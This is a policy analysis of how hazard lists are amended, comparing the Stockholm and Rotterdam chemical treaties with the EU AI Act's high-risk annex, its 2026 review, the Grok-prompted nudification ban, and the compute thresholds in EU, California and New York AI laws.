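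The committee had recommended listing chlorpyrifos, and many countries supported this. Russia opposed the listing and disputed that chlorpyrifos met the criteria. On 8 May the COP put chlorpyrifos on the agenda of its next meeting, in 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). Of the ten chemicals up for listing, the COP added two and postponed the other eight.

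The two treaties have different rules for settling a disagreement.

| | Stockholm Convention | Rotterdam Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a listing | Ends or restricts production and use | Requires information and consent in trade |
| Decision rule | Consensus or, as a last resort, a three-fourths vote | Consensus only |
| Exemptions for particular uses | Yes | None |
| Can a party opt out of a listing? | Yes | No |
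| Chlorpyrifos in May 2025 | Listed with 22 exemptions | Postponed to 2027 |

Parties to the Stockholm Convention rarely need to vote, but the possibility of a vote changes how they negotiate. The review committee moved endosulfan, another insecticide, through all three review stages by majority vote, despite objections from India and others. A government that knows it can lose a vote has good reason to accept a listing in return for an exemption. The endosulfan decision, which the Government of Canada has reproduced, contains exemptions for particular crops and pests.

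A Rotterdam objector can simply refuse, and the other parties have less to offer for its consent. Russia's conduct fits this explanation. In the Stockholm talks it asked for an exemption for rapeseed, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* (2025), and got it. It blocked the Rotterdam listing, where it had no exemption to ask for.

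Since the treaties differ in several ways, this comparison can't show how much of the result is due to voting. A better test comes from within the Rotterdam Convention, where listing a chemical requires consensus but some other decisions can be put to a vote. In 2019 its parties voted to adopt a compliance mechanism after 15 years of negotiations. At the same meeting they failed to list five chemicals, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–20 September 2024* (2024) recounts.

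Objectors say that a Rotterdam listing is more restrictive than it looks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats pesticides in Annex III as highly hazardous, and a separate global framework aims to end the use of such pesticides in agriculture by 2035. Argentina says that private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban, which shuts its farmers out of some markets. Observers replied that the main schemes had already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous, so a listing may do little extra damage. Some delegates also thought that a Rotterdam listing could interfere with treaties that already control the same chemical.

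On the REACH lists, decisions were quick where duties were light. The Rotterdam record suggests that light duties are not enough to make decisions quick if one government can block a listing. The EU AI Act avoids this problem for its list of high-risk uses, because no single government can veto an addition. The drafters of a global AI treaty would have to choose a rule for adding to its list, and a country with a large AI industry would have reason to prefer consensus, which would let it block additions.

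### Chrysotile asbestos

The longest Rotterdam dispute is over chrysotile, or white asbestos, a mineral fibre that manufacturers mix into cement sheets and pipes. Inhaling it causes cancer. In 2006 the parties agreed that chrysotile met all the criteria for listing, but put off the decision until their next meeting in 2008, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–16 September 2016* (2016). They have failed to agree at every meeting since. Six parties opposed the listing in May 2025.

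The parties settled the scientific question in 2006, when chrysotile passed the evidence threshold. Chrysotile has therefore waited 19 years to be listed, and will have waited 21 by the next meeting, for reasons other than the threshold. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that producer countries are responsible for almost all the remaining blockages at the Convention.

A blockage can end without a change in the rules. In 2025, after delays of about ten years, every party agreed to list the pesticide carbosulfan and a concentrated form of another pesticide, fenthion. The countries that had blocked the listings used these pesticides but did not produce them. A country that uses a pesticide can switch to another product, while one that makes a pesticide or mines asbestos has a continuing reason to object.

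Supporters of listing tried to get around the veto in 2023 by proposing a new annex for chemicals that the COP had failed to list. The same information and consent procedure would have applied among the countries that ratified the annex, so blocking countries could have stayed out while the others went ahead. The parties could vote on the proposal because it amended the treaty itself, but it narrowly missed the required three-fourths majority.

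Kazakhstan proposed the opposite remedy in 2025, a rule allowing the COP to remove an agenda item that was still unresolved after three ordinary meetings. This would have shortened the agenda, but it would also have let an objector permanently block a chemical's listing by objecting at three meetings. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

### Chlorinated paraffins

Majority voting does not prevent long delays. The Stockholm committee took ten years to recommend listing short-chain chlorinated paraffins, oily chemicals used in metalworking fluids, rubber and plastics. It discussed them at several meetings, partly because they had so many uses. The COP listed them in 2017 but allowed several uses to continue.

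By then industry had a close substitute in medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which have 14 to 17 carbon atoms instead of 10 to 13 and many of the same uses. A campaign group, Alaska Community Action on Toxics, told the committee in 2022 that the short-chain listing had led producers to switch to them. It cited a study that found higher concentrations of the medium-chain chemicals in three quarters of samples from around the world. When the committee collected production figures in 2023, 16 countries and the EU together reported about 920,000 tonnes a year.

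The UK nominated the medium-chain group in 2021, but only mixtures with at least 45% chlorine by weight. Swiss, EU and Norwegian participants warned that mixtures just below this limit contain some of the same harmful molecules, so a producer could escape the ban by using slightly less chlorine. They wanted to define the group by its molecules, while others preferred the percentage because manufacturers can check it more easily. The committee worked out a combined definition in 2024, the COP's negotiators reopened it in 2025, and the final entry covers mixtures that meet either definition.

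The COP again added exemptions that were not on the committee's list. Some of the exemptions for military equipment, ammunition and replacement parts can run until 2041, 20 years after the nomination. At the end of the meeting, the EU asked parties to stop making such late requests, although an observer recalled that the EU itself had asked for defence exemptions for these chemicals.

### UV-328, the listing that governments reopened

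The late request on UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, came two years after the listing. In September 2022 an international association of aerospace manufacturers told the committee that UV-328 had a few critical uses in aircraft, but that the industry was replacing it and did not need an exemption. The committee recommended exemptions for cars, medical equipment and other products, and the COP listed UV-328 in May 2023 without one for the aircraft uses.

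The association was wrong. UV-328 was still in the sealing tape and adhesives of nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than 60 countries. Some governments feared that taking delivery of the planes would break the treaty, and several opted out of the UV-328 listing. In 2025 Ethiopia proposed a five-year exemption.

Each plane contains only 8 or 9 grams of UV-328, so 4,000 planes contain about 35 kilograms, compared with annual production of more than 1,000 tonnes before the listing. Opponents were more worried about the precedent than the quantity. Colombia, Mexico and Kyrgyzstan objected to the amendment, and IPEN, the network of campaign groups, said that it would penalise companies and countries that had already stopped using UV-328. Giulia Carlini of the Center for International Environmental Law warned in an interview for *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*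 (Krishnamurthy, 2025) that other old listings could now be reopened.

The COP granted the exemption for use only, until the end of 2030 at the latest. Countries that rely on it must report every year on how much they use and on their progress with the phase-out. The COP also strongly urged parties not to amend a listing in this way again, but this is not binding.

### Do the exemptions undo the scientific review?

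Defenders of the exemptions can say that without them there might have been no chlorpyrifos ban. The Rotterdam result shows what can happen when negotiators have little to trade, and the UV-328 case shows that governments will opt out of a listing they can't comply with. Countries that wanted exemptions also compromised. China and India had suggested exemptions for public health uses, such as killing insects in towns, but the final decision includes none of these. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 2 May 2025* (2025) adds that it is hard to deny countries a common pesticide while nearly two million people face catastrophic hunger.

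Some late requests also contain information that companies or governments had not given the committee in time. One African member questioned whether anyone had tested the alternatives on maize in tropical conditions, because the draft evaluation cited only a study from Brazil.

Critics answer that late requests don't get the examination that early ones do. PAN International (2025), the Pesticide Action Network's global body, complains that the COP increased the number of exemptions from 7 to 22 without any expert review. Allowing late requests also gives companies less reason to cooperate with the committee, because they can wait and ask governments for an exemption at the COP.

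The aircraft exemption is fairly easy to defend, because the industry had made a genuine mistake, the quantity was tiny and users must report on their progress. The chlorpyrifos exemptions for maize and cotton are harder to justify, because the committee's negotiators had already considered both crops and found affordable alternatives. If African governments had new evidence from their own fields, the COP could have asked the committee to assess it before allowing five more years of use on two major world crops.

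## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses and its first annual review

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses should be easier to change than the chemical lists, because the Commission drafts the change itself and no single government can veto it. Yet more than two years after the Act entered into force in August 2024, the list appears to have only its original entries. The Commission's first annual review came out in May 2026, more than nine months late, and led to no amendment of the list. Parliament and the Council, however, banned a new kind of AI system only six months after a public scandal. They used ordinary legislation, the slow process that an amendable list is supposed to make unnecessary.

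### What Annex III covers

Annex III lists 25 specific uses in eight areas. A system counts as high-risk if its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intends it for one of these uses. Several of the examples below come from the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
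| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions, scoring exams, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Sorting CVs, monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Assessing who may become a victim of crime, judging the reliability of evidence |
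| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote |

A system built for a listed use can avoid the strict duties if its provider concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. Under the AI Act, a company therefore makes the first decision about its own product, whereas the parties to the Stockholm Convention decide on exemptions together.

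### What the Commission may add

Article 7, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a new use to pose a risk at least equal to that of the listed uses and to fall within one of the eight areas.

This condition makes Annex III less flexible than the REACH Candidate List, whose "equivalent level of concern" clause can cover new kinds of hazard. The AI Act also has an equivalence test, but it applies only within the eight existing areas. If a system endangers people in any other area, the Commission can't add it by delegated act, however strong the evidence.

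To judge the risk, the Commission must consider 11 criteria. These include the extent of use and harm, whether people can opt out of the system's decision, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever uses it, and how large the benefits are. The Commission must also consider whether existing EU law prevents the harm or offers redress, which gives it a ready reason to leave a use off the list.

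Only the Commission can start the procedure for amending Annex III. Governments and campaigners can try to persuade it, but neither has a formal right to propose a use. Governments do have the right to propose chemicals under REACH and the Stockholm Convention.

Adding a ninth area requires an ordinary law. The European Union's *Article 112 Evaluation and review* requires the Commission to report on the need for new or wider areas by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that. The Commission may propose a change sooner but is not required to. If it waited until the deadline and the law then took as long as the AI Act did (just over three years from proposal to signature), the law would be signed in late 2031, and companies would then need time to prepare.

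### The shortest realistic time for a delegated act

The current rules are in Article 97, which Parliament and the Council updated in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 97 sets a time limit for only one step.

| Step | Limit in the AI Act | Shortest realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission gathers evidence, applies the Article 7 test and drafts the act | None | 3 months |
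| National experts and the public comment on the draft | None | 1 month |
| The Commission translates and adopts the act | None | 1 month |
| Parliament and the Council can object | 3 months, or 6 if either extends | 3 months |
| The EU publishes the act and it enters into force | None | 1 month |
| Total | | 9 months |

Apart from the three months for objections, the figures in the last column are rough estimates for an undisputed case. An extension would bring the total to a year. In an emergency, Parliament and the Council could declare early that they will not object, which might reduce the total to about six months.

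Even a year would be quick compared with REACH's Annex XIV, where adding tetraethyllead took more than nine years. But the estimate covers only the time after the Commission decides to act, and the AI Act sets no deadline for that decision. The annual review is meant to make the Commission regularly consider whether to act.

### How the Commission carried out the review

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III or the list of banned practices needs amending. The first assessment was due in August 2025. The Commission missed that date and then told a member of Parliament that it would finish in April 2026, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026). The Commission published the review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), on 20 May 2026.

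The Commission used three sources of evidence. In May and June 2025 it questioned national governments at four meetings of subgroups of the AI Board, where the member states are represented. From 6 June to 18 July it ran a public consultation, which drew 547 responses. Companies submitted 150 of these, more than any other type of organisation, and civil society organisations submitted 56.

The Commission also went through all 3,791 incidents recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It sorted them by the part of the law that might cover them. It gave only rough proportions, so the numbers below are approximate.

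| Category | Share | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or covered by other laws such as data protection | Almost half | 1,900 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars | 10% | 380 |
| Unlabelled deepfakes, and risks that were only hypothetical | 10% | 380 |
| Examined further as possible banned practices | 20% | 760 |
| Examined further as possible high-risk uses | 10% | 380 |

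The last two rows cover the roughly 30% of incidents that the Commission examined in detail. Many of those in the eight Annex III areas involved uses already on the list, such as facial recognition of suspects. Others involved uses that seemed less risky than those listed, such as cameras that detect traffic offences. But a considerable number didn't clearly match any listed use, and many of these were political disinformation campaigns.

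The database collects incidents automatically, mostly from news reports, so it is biased toward harms that journalists notice. They are likely to notice a fake video of a politician but will rarely hear about a tenant rejected by a screening program, and the tenant may not know that a program was involved. Many of the harms that Annex III addresses are similarly hard to notice, so a shortage of recorded incidents is weak evidence that a use is safe. The Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete and that many summaries were too short for a firm classification.

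### Why the Commission left Annex III unchanged

Many governments told the Commission that they saw no need to amend the list, and seven confirmed this in writing. They thought amending it would be premature because the rules for high-risk systems did not apply yet and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems those rules cover.

About 20% of the responses to the consultation, around 110, asked for new uses or areas to be added to the list. The Commission reports that a substantial number of respondents considered the list adequate, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, so the 20% is a more useful figure than the satisfied majority.

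These were the main candidates for listing and the Commission's answers.

| Use | Who raised it | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Companion and therapy chatbots | One government and many respondents | Existing rules cover the worst cases; monitor closely |
| Personalised tools for independent learning | A government | Little evidence of high risk in most cases, and no known incidents |
| Licences for driving, firearms and explosives | One government | Scant evidence; monitor |
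| Tenant screening, access to telecoms and utilities, other types of insurance | Respondents | Clarify some cases in guidelines; monitor the rest |
| Debt collection | Respondents | Monitor how common it is and whom it harms |
| Infrastructure systems that are not safety components | Respondents | Monitor |
| Political disinformation | Incident database | Clarify in guidelines whether the election entry covers it; monitor |

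The Commission's main reasons were a lack of practical experience and of evidence of harm. Lack of experience is sometimes a good reason to wait, because a new entry may duplicate an existing one whose scope is still unclear. Companies were also still working out whether the original list covered them, and an early change would have made that harder.

But experience with the rules is not one of the criteria in Article 7, which mostly concern the AI system and the people it affects. A debt collector's software can harm people whether or not the AI Act applies to it yet. The Commission notes in its report that Parliament and the Council designed the reviews to start before the high-risk rules apply. If the Commission can postpone a decision just because those rules do not apply yet, the early reviews cannot do much.

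The evidence on companion chatbots is harder to dismiss, because both a government and many respondents raised the issue. These products offer friendship or emotional support, and a bad one can harm a vulnerable user's mental health. The Commission replied that a chatbot that treats an illness falls under the EU's medical device rules, that the AI Act already bans the most manipulative systems, and that a chatbot that recognises emotions is already high-risk. Most other companion chatbots don't match any use on the high-risk list.

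None of the eight areas obviously covers these chatbots either. The Commission could try to treat emotional support as an essential service, but a company that objected would have a plausible case in court. If no area fits, the Commission would lack the power to list chatbots, even if years of monitoring produced excellent evidence. Parliament and the Council would have to pass a law, and the Commission does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

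### How old the evidence was

When the Commission published the review, the newest incidents in it were almost a year old and the oldest were more than 28 months old. The consultation had closed ten months earlier, and the meetings with governments had taken place almost a year earlier.

The Commission updated some of the text but not the analysis. For example, it wrote that a fuller assessment of the banned practices would be possible once the bans had applied for at least a year, but by publication they had applied for more than 15 months. It also described a proposed delay to the high-risk duties as still under negotiation, although Parliament and the Council had reached a deal on 7 May.

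An AI product and its number of users can change a great deal in ten months, a period that would hardly matter for a chemical such as PFOA because the molecule stays the same. The review did not include the biggest AI scandal in Europe that winter because its incident data ended seven months too early.

### The Grok scandal and the ban on nudification

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. On 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, users began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photos. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that about 65% of the images contained sexualised depictions of people.

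The Commission concluded that such a system was not illegal under the AI Act, although many people had assumed it was. The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause significant harm. An app that digitally undresses someone in a photo seriously harms that person without manipulating them into doing anything.

Parliament and the Council closed the gap by adding the bans on non-consensual sexual material and child sexual abuse material to Article 5.

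| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus to simplify the AI Act, without a new ban |
| 31 December 2025 | The flood of Grok images begins |
| 8 January 2026 | X restricts the feature |
| 15 January | 57 members of Parliament call for a ban under the AI Act |
| 26 January | The Commission opens an investigation into X under a different law, the Digital Services Act |
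| 11 February | France and Spain have wording for a ban in a Council document |
| 10 March | The Council adds a ban to its version of the Omnibus |
| 18 March | Parliament's civil liberties committee approves a ban |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position by 569 votes to 45 |
| 7 May | Parliament and the Council agree on a joint text |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the law by 423 votes to 57 |
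| 29 June | The Council adopts the law |
| 27 July | The law enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans apply |

The law was adopted six months after the scandal, and the bans began to apply 11 months after it. The procedural lag was four and a half months, counting from the French and Spanish text described in Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*. The effect lag, from adoption to application, was five months.

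The recognition lag was much longer. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude, which removed the clothes from photos of women, became so notorious that its maker withdrew it within days. More than six and a half years then passed before anyone formally proposed text for a ban in the AI Act. Respondents to the Commission's consultation had also raised AI-generated nude images in the summer of 2025, half a year before the Grok scandal. The annual review was supposed to pick up such warnings, and with an August 2025 deadline it could have done so in time. When the Commission officially reported the gap in May 2026, Parliament and the Council had already agreed to close it.

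### Why the supposedly slow route won

Only a new law could ban nudification apps, because the Commission has no power to amend Article 5 by delegated act. It also could not have added the apps to Annex III, because sexual images fit none of the annex's eight areas. Even if it could have, the apps would have remained legal as long as their makers met the duties for high-risk systems.

The law probably passed so quickly mainly because a suitable bill already existed. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus six weeks before the scandal, so supporters of a ban only had to amend it. The bill also had a deadline, because its main purpose was to postpone the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* confirms that legislators gave the postponement "utmost priority" because of that date.

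The deadline also gave supporters of the ban some leverage, because companies badly wanted the postponement and governments could hold it up. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill if it had no ban. Hardly anyone wanted to defend nudification apps in public, whereas a whole industry and several governments had a stake in the continued use of chlorpyrifos.

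Some policymakers did not think a ban was necessary. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* notes that the Parliament's lead negotiators left it out of their first draft. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thought existing laws might be enough, especially the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. But the Digital Services Act mainly regulates online platforms, and many nudification tools are separate apps. The Commission confirmed in March that the AI Act did not cover these systems, which made it much harder to argue that nothing needed to change.

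Legislators also needed less evidence than the Commission would have. The Commission would have to show that a new high-risk use poses at least as much risk as the listed ones, and companies could challenge its assessment in court. Parliament and the Council must respect fundamental rights and justify the restriction, but they need not apply the 11 criteria or compare one harm with another. They could act on the grounds that the images were plainly abusive and the apps were spreading.

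Ordinary legislation is therefore fast when there is a scandal, a bill to amend and little organised opposition, but it is not a dependable way to keep a list up to date. Debt collection software is unlikely to cause an outcry like the one over Grok, and there will usually be no suitable bill halfway through Parliament. The AI Act took more than three years to pass.

Speed also left some difficult questions for later. The bans apply to a system intended to make such material, and to a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This second test depends partly on what a system can do, whereas Annex III depends on what its provider intends it for, so a provider can't escape the ban simply by advertising a different purpose. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points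 out that no safeguard is perfect. Regulators and courts will therefore have to decide how often safeguards can fail and still count as reasonable and adequate.

### The price of the new law

The same law postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, almost three and a half years after the EU adopted the AI Act. The duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys start in August 2028.

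The main official reason was that the technical standards were late. Standards give companies a detailed way to comply with general duties, such as managing risks. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

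The Commission originally proposed to start the duties six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date instead, which is easier for companies to plan around but keeps the duties suspended even if the remaining standards arrive early.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, the Act covers it only if the company later makes significant changes to its design. A hiring program sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if its maker does not make such changes. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

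The postponement also weakens the annual reviews. Governments told the Commission that they wanted practical experience before changing Annex III, and there will be very little before 2028. The 2026 and 2027 reviews could therefore end the same way as the first. The Commission could instead take advantage of the delay by expanding the list before the duties start. If it added tenant screening in 2027, landlords and software makers would have some notice, and nobody would have to redo work on duties already in force.

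### What has happened since the review

The Commission said in May that its next review was due in 2026. There was no sign of a second report by early December. The Commission also does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing Annex III.

The Commission has made more progress on the guidelines, although these are late too. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission published a draft on 19 May, the day before the annual review, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026). The final version does not seem to have appeared yet.

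The guidelines could change what Annex III covers in practice without any amendment. The list already includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote. If the Commission interprets this broadly, many tools for political disinformation will count as high-risk, and neither Parliament nor the Council will have a formal chance to object. This would be faster than a delegated act, but less legally secure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that disagrees with a broad reading could ignore it and defend its own reading in court, which would be harder if the list named the use explicitly.

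## Compute and capability thresholds in EU and US state law

Annex III lists particular uses, so it is a poor fit for a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can mark exams, write software and explain virology. For the most powerful of these models, the EU, California and New York use a compute threshold, which applies to new models automatically. Changing the threshold is harder. The Commission has the power to change it but does not appear to have tried, and California's legislators deleted a clause that would have given a state official a similar power. AI companies write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so these change much faster, in one case within six weeks.

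### What the number measures

FLOP in these laws is a total, not a speed. Researchers usually estimate it with a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

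Training a hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Training it on 18 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just above the threshold. Users would probably struggle to tell the two versions apart.

The same calculation works for real models whose developers publish the figures. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction is counted in the calculation.

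| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, September 2024) | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
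| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, January 2026) | 32 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

These estimates leave out most later training, although the laws count it. Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Developers of closed models rarely publish their compute figures, so outsiders have to guess from what they know about each developer's chips.

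The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows early how much compute training will use, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the explanation in a recital of the AI Act that companies need to plan training and allocate computing resources in advance.

### The EU rule

Article 51 of the AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has them.

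Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

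The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, according to the text of Article 51 reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, test results and autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there.

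A designation is an individual decision, so the objection period for delegated acts does not apply. Designation is probably the EU's fastest way to deal with a single dangerous model, but the developer's next model may need a new decision.

The Commission needs a delegated act to change the number, with the same time for objections as an addition to Annex III. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission could adjust the value or introduce additional thresholds. Under Article 51, it must act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The article sets no deadline for considering a change, whereas Annex III has an annual review.

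The European Commission does not appear to have used this power, since its online copy of the law, *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. Far more models exceed the threshold now than when legislators chose it. The research group Epoch AI considers GPT-4, released in March 2023, the first model above it, and had identified more than 30 by June 2025. There is no reliable public count for late 2026, but the number must be well above 30.

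### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

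Some of the law's requirements also depend on revenue. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. A start-up with a very large model but revenue below that threshold is therefore exempt from the framework requirement.

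SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until 1 June 2026. The department sends its report to the Legislature, which must pass a new law to change the threshold.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, a power similar to amending an annex. The final version provides for an advisory report instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the removal of this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee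 does not record which of them objected to this clause.

Requiring a bill makes California's updates slower than the EU's, though perhaps not by much. A senator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect about three months later. If legislators handled the department's first recommendations equally fast, a new threshold could apply in January 2028, a year after the department's deadline. An undisputed EU delegated act would take around nine months once the Commission decided to act. The bigger difference is that a bill has to compete with everything else before the Legislature for time and votes, and the governor can veto it. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53.

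SB 53 also encourages the department to keep a simple numerical threshold. When making recommendations, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, while a capability threshold does badly on all three, even though it is more closely tied to the risks the law is meant to address. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

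### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in compute to train, or $5 million for some "distilled" models, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law*. Distillation means training a small model on a large model's answers, which can give it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

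Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amended Act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copies California's thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million and drops the separate test for distilled models. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's effective date.

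A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will report to the governor and legislature starting in January 2028 and may recommend updates. The office can also issue regulations, for instance to require more reporting. But the compute threshold is in the Act itself, so changing it would almost certainly require another act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
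|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
| First recommendations due | No date | 1 January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who can change the number? | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Legislature | Legislature |

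### The threat of federal preemption

Congress could make both state laws irrelevant by overriding them, which US lawyers call preemption. Three proposals in 2026 would have done so at least in part:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes it.
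- In July, they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which sets a single national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), says that coverage would depend on how much a company spends on AI research and development.
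- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these appears to have become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in a House committee. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. California's and New York's thresholds therefore still stand, but legislators in both states have less reason to update thresholds that Congress might soon replace.

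### How a compute threshold goes out of date

As training gets cheaper, ordinary models start to exceed a fixed compute threshold. Judging by the roughly 31 million chip-hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 8 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price for such chips in 2025, that costs about $16 million, which many companies can afford. In April 2025 the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

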